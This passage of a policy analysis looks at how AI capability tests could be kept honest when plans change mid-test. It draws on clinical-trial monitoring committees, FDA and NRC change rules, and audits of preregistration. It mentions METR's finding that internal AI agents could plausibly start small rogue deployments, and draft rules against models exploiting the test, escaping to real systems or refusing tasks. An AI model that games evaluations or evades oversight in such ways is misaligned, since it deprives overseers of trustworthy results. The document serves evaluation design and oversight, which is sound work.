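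The project also produced a template for a charter, the committee's written rules. Its ten sections cover topics including the committee's role, its membership, how it reaches decisions and whom it reports to. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter should state which recommendations the committee can make, how many members form a quorum and who may see which data.

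Suppose a company is testing a heart drug. In the open session of a committee meeting, the company's staff can discuss how quickly hospitals are recruiting patients and how many patients have dropped out. The staff then leave, and in the closed session an independent statistician shows the committee how the drug and placebo groups are doing. This statistician prepares the figures but isn't a member of the committee and takes no part in decisions about changing the trial. The FDA prefers this arrangement, though Grant and colleagues found that the trial's own statistician often did the job.

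The committee usually recommends that the trial continue as designed, and its report can be a single sentence. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics, the trial's leaders don't see the interim results and learn only whether the committee recommends continuing.

In a clinical trial, the sponsor makes the final decision. Most of the opinion that Grant and colleagues gathered favoured this, because the organisers are ultimately responsible for the trial. There is also a regulatory check, since the FDA may ask for the committee's minutes after the trial. An AI test has two responsible parties, the developer and the institute, who may want opposite things, and there is usually no regulator to read the minutes. If the monitor could only advise, each party could follow only the advice it liked. The evaluation plan should therefore make the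 monitor's ruling binding when the two disagree.

### Why the committee doesn't redesign the trial

The FDA wants charters to state that monitoring committee members have no role in redesigning the trial, because members who know which group is doing better could pick an outcome that looks good by chance. If news from another trial gives a reason to change the design, the sponsor or a steering committee should propose the change, because they have not yet seen their own trial's results.

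The committee can recommend changes for safety, such as a lower dose. It can also decide whether to make a change that the planners specified in advance. The FDA suggests that an independent committee may be useful for this decision even in a trial with only one treatment group, which is the closest medical equivalent to a test of a single AI model. The FDA advises the committee to discuss hypothetical cases with the sponsor while the trial is still being designed.

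A data monitoring committee protects a trial from biased changes mostly by keeping the results away from the people who make the changes. A testing institute could do the same by having one engineer score the runs and send the totals only to the monitor. The institute's managers could then decide whether to repair a network without knowing how close the model was to the threshold.

Committees sometimes advise on a new main outcome. *Azithromycin versus standard care in patients with mild-to-moderate COVID-19 (ATOMIC2)* describes a trial whose main outcome was originally death or respiratory failure needing mechanical ventilation. When 109 patients had reached day 28, none had died or needed a ventilator. The organisers changed the main outcome in line with their committee's advice, and Britain's medicines regulator approved the change. With no events in either group, the original outcome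 couldn't show which treatment was doing better, although other measurements might have.

The same argument would fail in the invented hacking test. If the model has solved none of the 20 networks by day 10, that is already a good result for the developer. Replacing the networks with easier ones would be a change made because of the score.

### The ACTT-1 trial of remdesivir

The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) started the ACTT-1 trial in February 2020 to compare the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo in adults hospitalised with Covid-19. The main outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, measured on a scale from death to being at home with no limits on activity. Studies in China then suggested that the illness could last longer than doctors had thought. NIAID's team worried that assessing patients only on day 15 might miss a real benefit.

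On March 22, the trial's statisticians proposed measuring the time to recovery instead. A patient counted as recovered after leaving hospital, or if they stayed only to avoid infecting others. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* reports that the statisticians were blinded, meaning they didn't know who was getting the drug. The trial team says the statisticians had also seen no outcome data. KQED's *Remdesivir*, reprinted from the medical news outlet STAT, reports that 77 patients had enrolled by then, while the trial team counted 72. Either figure is about 7% of the eventual total.

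| Date in 2020 | Event | Days after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 | Statisticians propose the new outcome | 0 |
| April 2 | NIAID finalises the change | 11 |
| April 16 | The change appears on the public trial registry | 25 |
| April 19 | Enrolment closes | 28 |
| April 27 | The monitoring board reviews the results | 36 |
| April 29 | NIAID and the drug's maker announce the results | 38 |

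This was fast for a clinical trial, but if a developer had made a similar proposal on the first day of a four-week AI test, the public would have learned of it three days before the findings were due.

Critics objected first to how the change was disclosed. In BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020), Dennis Bier and Arne Astrup pointed out that the registry showed the change but the announcements by the government and the manufacturer, Gilead, left it out. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) made the same complaint about NIAID director Anthony Fauci's White House appearance. CEBM's *The FDA has authorised remdesivir for use in COVID-19 patients* stressed that the researchers had switched outcomes only 13 days before the announcement.

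Those 13 days are counted from the registry entry, but NIAID had settled the change two weeks before that, so the late entry made the change look more suspicious than it was. Bier and Astrup also remarked that the sponsors were lucky to promote the only one of 24 secondary outcomes that had looked promising in a Chinese trial of the drug. *The Lancet* published that trial on April 29, more than five weeks after the proposal, so the statisticians couldn't have taken the idea from the published results. NIAID could have avoided much of the argument by posting the proposal on March 22, with the number of patients enrolled and a statement of what the statisticians had seen.

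Other critics objected to the new outcome itself. Steven Joffe, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT that such a weighty decision should rest on a more clinically important outcome. Peter Bach of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center thought the trial should have measured deaths. Blinding doesn't address this objection, because people who don't know the results can still choose a poor measure.

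Remdesivir did better than the placebo on both the new measure and the original one, so the change didn't create the favourable finding. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, reports a median recovery time of 10 days with the drug and 15 with the placebo. On the original day-15 scale, patients on remdesivir had 1.5 times the odds of improvement. By day 29, an estimated 11.4% of the remdesivir group and 15.2% of the placebo group had died, a difference that could have been due to chance.

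Even a change prompted entirely by information from outside the trial can need a statistical correction if the trial could already have stopped early on the old outcome. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate it. Patients who do well on one outcome tend to do well on the other, so a trial that stops because of a lucky result on the first is likely to have a lucky result on the second too. In a simulated example, where the two test statistics had a correlation of about 0.7, the new outcome had to reach 2.09 standard errors at the third analysis, compared with 1.96 for a single test at the same 2.5% level. ACTT-1 seems not to have needed the correction, since nobody had analysed the old outcome before the change.

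The monitoring board could do little in such a fast trial. NIAID had planned interim reviews after a third and two thirds of the required 400 recoveries. But 1,063 patients joined in 58 days, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery*. The board held no interim review of whether the drug worked, and first considered that question eight days after enrolment had closed. The FDA doubts that a full committee is practical for short trials. Where oversight is still critical, it suggests planned pauses or a faster independent monitor, and an AI test would need something similar.

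### How monitoring committees go wrong

There is little systematic evidence about monitoring committees sharing interim results with a trial's leaders. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* reviewed 162 articles on the subject. Only six were surveys of monitoring practice, and none focused on sharing results. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and individual trials.

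Some monitoring committees are independent only in name. In the protocol for *A Smart Service System for Spatial Intelligence and Onboard Navigation*, a trial of a navigation aid for people with impaired vision, the "data monitoring committee" consists of all the investigators. The lead investigator chairs it and has ultimate authority over the research. *i-MoMCARE*, a trial of mobile health technology in Cambodia, has a committee that is separate from the funders but includes the company providing the trial's technical support. Two protocols are too few to establish how common this is, but they give readers a reason to check who a committee's members are.

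The way committee members are appointed can also put subtler pressure on them. If sponsors keep choosing from a small circle, a member who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be agreeable. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 committee members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK, many of whom described recruitment as somewhat exclusive. One had received training specific to the role, and most had learned on the job. The researchers deliberately chose experienced people, so newer members might have given different answers.

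Few people can serve as independent monitors, partly because the best-informed experts have usually worked with the companies concerned. Ellenberg's *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) describes this tension between knowledge and independence. Sponsors typically exclude their own employees and the trial's investigators, but it is harder to decide whether to exclude someone who owns a few shares or is running another study for the same company.

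Sponsors can also go beyond or against a board's advice. After reviewing the ACTT-1 results, the board advised that NIAID's next trial did not need a placebo-only group. NIAID went further and offered remdesivir to the patients who had been receiving the placebo. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, called this a lost opportunity to learn whether the drug saves lives. Clifford Lane, NIAID's clinical director, asked how many patients critics would put at risk for slightly stronger proof. KQED also quotes Richard Chaisson of Johns Hopkins, who ended a tuberculosis trial because he thought patients were at too much risk, although its board had recommended continuing.

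Both decisions are defensible because the organisers were trying to protect patients. A developer that overruled a monitor a week before launch would be more likely to have commercial reasons.

### METR's pilot with four developers

Early in 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot. The pilot shows what an outsider can obtain from several competing companies and what it may have to concede, although METR did not referee disputes between a developer and another testing institute.

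METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

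METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and in response to their comments METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

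The companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR explicitly mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the disclosure of any information. If a company had left after seeing a damaging private report, readers might never have known that it had taken part. Silent exit probably made it easier to recruit four rivals for a first attempt, but it would be a bad rule for a monitor, because a developer could wait for an unwelcome ruling and then leave with no public record of the monitor's involvement.

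METR acknowledges that depending on companies for access affected its work. It offered silent exit partly to maintain good relations with them, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with supporting its growth, which suggests that funding from outside the industry doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator that needs the companies' cooperation.

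The process would also have to move faster. METR's assessment window closed on March 16 and its report came out on May 19, about nine weeks later. A week's notice is reasonable for a report on a whole industry, but it would use up a quarter of a four-week testing window. Before ruling, a referee could give both sides only an hour or two to correct factual errors.

### Who could referee an AI test

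The referee has to understand a technical fault, answer within about half a day and have little to gain from either result. No existing group obviously meets all three requirements.

| Candidate | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Another testing institute | Already has the technical skills | May need the same developer's goodwill for its next test |
| A government institute | Can have cleared staff and secure systems | May be running the test itself, or be subject to political instructions |
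| The auditors promised under the White House accord | Will already know the company | The developer hires them |
| University researchers | Depend less on access to unreleased models | May lack clearance and free time at short notice |
| Former staff of developers or institutes | Know how tests go wrong | May own shares or hope to return |

A panel drawn from several of these groups would probably work better than one drawn from a single group. Deciding who chooses and pays its members is harder. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four drug companies faced this problem when they set up one committee for shared safety studies. They struggled to find independent candidates because all four had worked for years with many of the leading experts. A contract research organisation, which runs studies for drug companies, acted as go-between and passed on the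 members' fees. In hindsight, the companies could have let this organisation or a professional society find the candidates as well.

AI developers could pay into a common fund in the same way. A neutral body would keep a list of referees and assign them in rotation, so that neither side could choose the referee for a particular test. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Such a body could keep the list, but policymakers would first have to create it. Until then, a university or professional society could keep the list and assign referees for a few developers and institutes.

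Conflict-of-interest rules from clinical trials may need adjusting for AI tests. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery*, a trial protocol, excludes anyone who has collaborated with the research team in the past three years and gives members 48 hours to report a new conflict. That deadline would suit an AI test, although 24 hours would be better if the test window is one week. Excluding anyone who has worked with any frontier developer in the past three years might rule out most of the people who know how to run these tests. The FDA warns against defining independence so rigidly that the most knowledgeable researchers can't serve. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. For a referee, a shorter exclusion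 period would probably be enough if past work is disclosed in the change log.

The panel's work needn't cost much. If three of the eight changes in the four-week test go to a panel of two, and each request takes each member four hours, the work totals 24 hours, or 40 if each member also spends a day learning the plan. Keeping two qualified people available for four weeks, including weekends, would cost more than the hours they work.

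Access is easier to arrange for a referee than for an assessor, because the referee doesn't need to run the model. The panel needs only a description of the fault, the proposed repair and proof that the known solution fails to judge a broken network. Members would still have to sign confidentiality agreements, and they would need security clearance for a classified test. The parties should complete this paperwork before the testing window opens, since it could easily take longer than the test.

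The panel should also divide its work between two members. One would see the running score and the transcripts, watch for danger and have the power to stop the test. The other would rule on change requests without seeing the results. Each would need a deputy, and both should serve for a fixed term covering several tests, so that a developer that dislikes one ruling can't replace them before the next.

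## Pre-agreed decision rules: regulatory precedents and preregistered tests

Referees who can answer within half a day are hard to find, and every ruling still takes time. A developer and a testing institute can agree on responses to foreseeable events before testing starts, when neither knows the score. American regulators have long used such pre-agreed decision rules for drug trials and nuclear reactors, and a 2022 law extended them to medical devices.

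### Agreeing on a drug trial in advance

A drug company can spend years on a trial and then hear that the FDA considers the design inadequate. Under a law passed in 1997, it can reduce that risk by asking for a special protocol assessment. The FDA then agrees in advance that the critical parts of the design, such as who may join, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses, are good enough to support an application to sell the drug.

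Under the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company normally meets the agency before submitting the complete protocol with specific questions. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If the company sends unrequested revisions, the agency ordinarily treats the original request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period. Trials that have already started don't qualify.

The agreement has to be in writing. Once testing has begun, the law allows a change only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has emerged since the trial started. The issue must be crucial to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. Examples include new data that cast doubt on an endpoint, a safety concern about similar drugs, and the discovery that the company left relevant facts out of its request. A director who is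 considering rescinding an agreement must explain why in writing and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal.

The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. The agency attributes the low rate to its careful reviews, but the legal bar for rescinding an agreement is also high. The figure excludes changes that both sides accepted.

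The company runs the trial as agreed, and the FDA checks this when it reviews the application. If the company switches its endpoint without permission, it can still submit the results, but the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

An AI developer and an institute could copy most of this, but not the timetable. The FDA also allows itself 45 days to consider a change to an existing agreement, which is longer than an entire four-week test. The two sides would have to negotiate in the months before the testing window.

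They should also make the plan harder to reopen. The FDA can rescind an agreement even while reviewing the application, when it already has the trial's results. An institute with the same power might dislike a score and then find a scientific issue to justify changing the test. The plan could prevent this by requiring a referee who hasn't seen the results to confirm that the issue is real.

### Approving software updates in advance

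Makers of AI medical software often want to keep improving it after it goes on sale. Under the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the FDA may approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the maker can then make changes consistent with the plan without another application. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product approved by promising to fix it later.

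The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance for makers of AI medical software, asks for a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a company that sells software for flagging possible strokes in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. It would describe the modification as retraining the software on images from those scanners. The modification protocol might require a test on 2,000 scans never used for training, and allow release only if the new version missed no more strokes than the old one. The impact assessment would cover risks such as worse performance on older scanners.

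The FDA reviews the plan once, before the product goes on sale. After that, the manufacturer decides whether each update fits the plan. According to PolicyRisk, the agency can require updated labels, performance checks, and notices if the device fails to work. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that manufacturers using these plans have labelling and quality-system obligations, and the FDA can later inspect whether they meet these obligations.

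The law also prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. Manufacturers can often sell a new device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under the official text on GovInfo, they can compare the new device only with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not with one changed later under a plan. AI testers need the same protection when a developer keeps replacing the checkpoint. If five successive checkpoints each gain 4 percentage points on a short benchmark, none exceeds the one before by more than 5 points, but the last is 20 points above the version in the plan.

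### How reactor operators decide what needs permission

American nuclear operators make many changes without asking their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule that allows this is 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). It covers changes to the plant or its procedures as described in the operator's safety analysis report, and tests that the report doesn't describe.

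An operator always needs permission to change the technical specifications in its licence. Under the rule, it also needs permission for any change that meets at least one of eight criteria. Four cover a "more than minimal increase" in how often an accident occurs, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or the consequences of an accident or malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the methods of evaluation in the safety report.

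If the operator decides it doesn't need permission, it must write down why. It sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. It keeps records of plant changes until its licence ends, and records of tests and changed procedures for five years. NRC inspectors use these records to confirm that the changes were appropriate.

The duty to justify not asking for review is worth copying, although a report every two years would be useless in a four-week test. The easiest way to avoid any review is to label a significant change as trivial. An institute that repairs something without review should therefore record its reason for skipping review in the change log the same day, while the developer still has time to object.

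The criterion on methods of evaluation is the closest parallel to changing an AI test, because it concerns how the operator demonstrates safety. An operator may change part of a method without permission if the results stay essentially the same or become "conservative", meaning that they make the plant look no safer than before. An evaluation plan could similarly let the institute make repairs without review when they can only raise the model's score, as when it fixes an impossible network, and require review for anything that could lower the score. Fixing leaked answers could lower it, but the developer would reasonably want that done just as quickly, so the reviews would need a short deadline.

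| Precedent | Who applies the rule | What needs fresh approval | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protocol assessment | The drug company | Substantive changes to the agreed design | The FDA, when it reviews the application |
| Predetermined change control plan | The device maker | Significant changes that the plan doesn't cover | The FDA, through the conditions it sets and the maker's quality records |
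| 10 CFR 50.59 | The reactor operator | Changes that affect the technical specifications or meet any of the eight criteria | NRC inspectors, using the operator's written evaluations |

In each case the party that wants the change applies the rule. This is tolerable because a regulator with legal powers can check later. Few AI tests have such a regulator, and by the time one checked, the model would be on sale. It is safer for one side to apply the rule and the other to check within a day.

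### Committing to a test before the model exists

Regulators' experience doesn't show how much bias an early commitment prevents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, a paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon, measures this on two tasks whose answers the researchers already knew.

In one task, a language model read 100 reviews of scientific papers and judged whether a person or an AI had written each. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI could plausibly have written them, so the right answer was always a person. In the other task, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. It should pick the second day about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want to use the first task to show that AI is writing peer reviews, or the second to show that a diet treatment given between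 the two days works.

The team tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings. Some used a plain question, some included a hint about the desired answer, and others gave the model ten items at once or made its output more random. A configuration counted as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

The researchers first ran 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, configurations, thresholds, scoring rules and a definition of which future models would count. The main test used the first of the six eligible models that followed, Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after the registration.

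| Comparison | Configurations that gave a false result on one model | Failed to do so on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both tasks, from the last model before registration to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Most of the false results in the diary task were probably due to luck. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 24% reached the threshold. A configuration that had just reached it did so again on the next model 27% of the time, so choosing it gave the researcher hardly any advantage. In the peer review task, 12% of the combinations reached the threshold, but a configuration that had just reached it did so again 26% of the time. Some configurations evidently encouraged false results on more than one model. Preregistration stops a researcher from benefiting from a lucky result,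 but not from using a lenient method.

The researchers also considered someone who deliberately registers the most promising configuration. At least 60% of those choices still failed on the next model. Within a single company's models, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small. Both tasks were simple two-way choices, so the percentages may not apply to a hacking test.

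Waiting for a new model without committing to a method would not have helped much. Four of the six later models gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations, and someone free to try all 11 could have found it. The average wait for an eligible model would have been about two weeks. An institute could avoid the wait by using a developer's previous model to settle its rules before it gets access to the new one.

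The parties also need somewhere to record the rules. *Evaluation Cards* leaves both commitments made before a test and fixes made during it to separate preregistration systems. The institute could file the rules in one of these, with a date that neither side can change.

### The parts of a usable rule

Suppose the plan for the invented hacking test reads, "The institute will promptly fix faulty tasks." The two sides could sign this and still disagree about every fault, because they haven't settled what counts as faulty, who decides, or what happens if there is no time for a repair.

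A usable rule starts with a trigger, an event that requires someone to consult the rule, such as the failure of the script that follows the known solution through each network. It then sets a measurable condition, such as the solution failing twice on a fresh copy of the network, and the action to take if that condition is met. The action might be to repair the network and repeat all ten attempts. The rule also specifies who applies it and what to do if the action is impossible.

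The preregistration researchers want the definition of an eligible model to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Triggers and conditions should be equally precise, so that an outsider who reads them and looks at the evidence would reach the same decision as the institute.

Several rules can share a fallback. Call a network unresolved if a fault, cheating or refusals prevented a fair attempt and the institute had no time to repeat it. If the model has solved s networks and u are unresolved, then its score in a fair test would have been somewhere between

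s and s + u

The developer's claim fails if the model solves at least 5 of the 20 networks, regardless of how many are unresolved. The claim survives if the solved and unresolved networks together number fewer than 5. In any other case, the institute reports that the test did not settle the claim.

### Four draft rules

These drafts assume that running all 20 networks takes 12 days and that the institute needs the last two days of the window to write up its findings.

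| Event | Trigger | Condition | Action | Who applies it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced checkpoint | The developer says it will release a different version | The new version scores over 5 percentage points higher than the planned one on 200 short hacking tasks | Run all 20 networks on the new version and report both results; if the condition isn't met, the old results carry over | An institute engineer who hasn't seen the network scores | If the rerun can't finish by day 26, the findings cover only the planned version |
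| Faulty task | The daily solution script fails, or someone reports a fault | The known solution fails twice on a fresh copy, or an engineer can read the hidden string without breaking in | Repair the network, repeat all 10 attempts and report the score before and after | A results-blind engineer who didn't build the network | The network is unresolved |
| Exploitation of the test | A reviewer or detection program flags a success | Two reviewers separately find a method on the plan's forbidden list | Void the attempt, close the route and run one replacement | The two reviewers, who don't know the total score; the referee if they disagree | With no permitted success and fewer than 10 clean attempts, the network is unresolved |
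| Excessive refusals | The model declines a task or abandons it on safety grounds | It refuses at least 5 of 10 attempts on a network it hasn't solved | The developer supplies a version without refusal training within two days, and the institute repeats those networks | An engineer who sees the refusal counts but not the score | The networks are unresolved |

The checkpoint rule has a noticeable error rate. If both versions really solve half of the short tasks, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

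√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

About one unchanged model in six would therefore exceed the margin by chance and cause an unnecessary rerun. A model that had improved by 10 points would have the same chance of staying within the margin and not triggering a rerun. Using 800 tasks would cut both risks to about 2%. Even then, short tasks might miss an improvement that appears only in long attacks. If the comparison takes two days, the new version has to arrive by day 12 to leave time for a full rerun.

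The rule covers only improvement, so the old results still apply to a weaker checkpoint and will probably overstate its ability. A developer that wants the results to reflect the lower ability can extend the testing window and delay the release.

The rule for faulty tasks removes a reason for the developer to stall. In an earlier example, the model had solved four networks, three others were impossible, and the developer could protect its claim by asking questions until day 28. Under the draft, those three networks count as unresolved, so s + u is 7 and the claim is unsettled. The developer can save the claim only by letting the institute finish the repairs.

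For exploitation, the forbidden list has to name specific methods, such as looking up a published solution, attacking machines outside the task or reading the scoring software. Each voided attempt gets only one replacement, because a model that cheats constantly could otherwise occupy the institute for the whole window. An escape to a real system still calls for an immediate stop.

Refusals need different treatment from the invalid answers in the preregistration experiment. The researchers there reran each invalid answer once and then excluded it. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they discarded its results, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the food diaries. A research team can drop one model and still test others, but a safety test concerns a single model. Its refusals also aren't random, since it is most likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous. In the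 earlier example, where the model solved 4 networks and refused to start 8, the claim would stay unsettled until the institute had tried those 8 on the less restricted version.

An unsettled claim must have consequences for the developer. Otherwise, a company with a fixed release date might prefer "unsettled" to "failed" and launch anyway. The company could promise in the plan to apply the same safeguards if a claim is unsettled as it would if the claim had failed.

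### Where rules fail

Some events will fit no pre-agreed rule. The NRC had a similar problem with reactors whose safety case relies more on estimates of how likely each accident is. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the criteria in 50.59 may not readily apply to those plants, and operators that want to use the alternative must prepare exemption requests and proposed licence conditions. A four-week test is too short for a similar process. The plan needs a clause for unlisted events, under which the institute continues with the unaffected networks while the referee takes up to half a day to decide. The "substantial scientific issue" clause in the drug law is of this kind, since it is broad enough to cover unexpected events but a named official must give reasons in writing.

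Other triggers depend on judgement. The test in 50.59 used to be whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". NRC staff proposed deleting that phrase and allowing minimal increases in risk (NRC, 1999), but people can also disagree about what is minimal. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators settle the point with numerical risk estimates, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The July proposal had apparently not been made final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed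 under the same executive order.

Numerical thresholds should make decisions more consistent, but people still have to judge how to calculate the numbers. The NRC's proposal would also let operators change some methods of analysis without approval, as long as they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. Similarly, the 5-point margin in the checkpoint rule is only as reliable as the 200 tasks it is based on, so the plan should fix those tasks in advance too.

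Where judgement is unavoidable, the parties can at least find out beforehand how much reviewers disagree. They could give two reviewers the same 50 transcripts from an older model and ask which successes involved forbidden methods. If the reviewers disagree about ten of them, the list of forbidden methods needs rewriting before the testing window opens.

A rule can also look neutral but favour whoever drafted it. Suppose the developer proposes that the institute drop faulty networks and keep the threshold at a quarter of the rest. If the institute drops three, a quarter of the remaining 17 is 4.25, so the model must still solve 5 for the claim to fail, but has fewer networks on which to do it. The number needed falls to 4 only when the institute drops a fourth network. An institute could draft a rule that favours the opposite result by counting every refused network as solved.

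Both sides can look for such effects by applying each draft to the results of an earlier test and checking whether the score rises or falls. This won't reveal every effect, because the developer may know that its new model refuses far more often than the last one. The institute should therefore write the first draft, and the referee should approve the final wording, ideally before the developer has finished training the model.

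Even a fair rule that everyone follows can produce a meaningless number. In the preregistration experiment, one configuration that made the model's output more random gave a false result on the food diaries just before the registration, and again on Grok 4.20. A researcher who had registered that configuration would have followed the protocol perfectly and reported that a nonexistent treatment worked. METR had a standard rule for cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and still didn't trust the figure the rule produced.

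The FDA allows for this by not guaranteeing approval, even to a company that follows its agreed protocol exactly. The agency still judges whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. An evaluation plan should give the institute similar freedom, although this restores some of the discretion the rules were meant to remove. A reasonable limit would be to let the institute withhold a verdict if it records its reasons in the change log, but not replace the agreed score with one it prefers.

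## Records of changes: what audits of past records found

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the change log, where the institute has to record why it skipped a review or withheld a verdict. Someone also has to be able to trust that record later. Nobody seems to have compared AI tests that kept such a log with tests that didn't. But researchers in medicine and psychology have found that people who register a plan they are free to change usually depart from it, and often don't tell the reader.

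### Outcomes that changed without notice

Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers normally register the outcomes they will measure. The CONSORT guidelines, which hundreds of medical journals endorse, let them change those outcomes later if the published paper declares and explains the changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether five leading journals met this standard: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

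The team compared all 67 trials that the journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. A second researcher checked the first one's work, and a senior academic then repeated it. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Primary outcomes that papers reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
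| Trials with at least one primary outcome missing altogether | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| Secondary outcomes that papers reported at all | 451 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes that papers added without saying so | 365, or about 5 per trial |
| Share of new outcomes that papers declared as new | About 14% |
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |

The team didn't judge whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion, and many of the switches probably didn't. They cite an earlier review that included eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance. Switching had favoured significant results in half the trials.

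Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 80% of its letters but took 150 days on average, while the *BMJ* and *Annals* published all of theirs online immediately.

Journal editors tended to leave it to others to compare papers with their plans. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could do this, though it took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *JAMA* thought that inaccurate registry entries were mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registries. Both journals also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, but the papers in the study reported an average of five undeclared new ones.

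The editors of *Annals* made a better objection, that plans can be wrong and prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". That's true, but under CONSORT, researchers can already change a plan and are asked to declare the change. Goldacre and colleagues did this when they added two outcomes to their own study.

A 99-day delay would be too long for a frontier AI model, because the developer would often have released its next model by then.

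### Undisclosed departures in psychology

The journal *Psychological Science* awards a badge to papers whose authors registered a plan in public. To earn it, authors filled in a form with a space to disclose any departures from the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 papers that received the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Together, these papers had 38 registered plans.

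Claesen and colleagues couldn't properly check 11 of the plans. For four, they couldn't tell which document was the final version, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that their authors hadn't fully disclosed, even though Claesen and colleagues gave studies the benefit of the doubt where a plan was vague.

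Undisclosed changes most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). In the invented hacking test, the closest equivalents are decisions about how to count refusals and which networks to drop.

Some departures were harmless. One team recruited 81 children instead of 80 and reported the difference. Another used a rule that wasn't in its plan to exclude four people who hadn't followed instructions, and reported that including them would not have changed any of the results.

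A much larger audit, *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting papers. It found that 52% of the studies it assessed left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed a hypothesis's predicted direction. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that more than two-thirds of preregistered studies reported a hypothesis that was not in the plan.

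These findings suggest that a disclosure form at the end isn't enough, because the badge already came with one. By then, researchers may have forgotten small decisions they made months earlier, or no longer think of them as changes. The findings don't prove that a running log would have helped.

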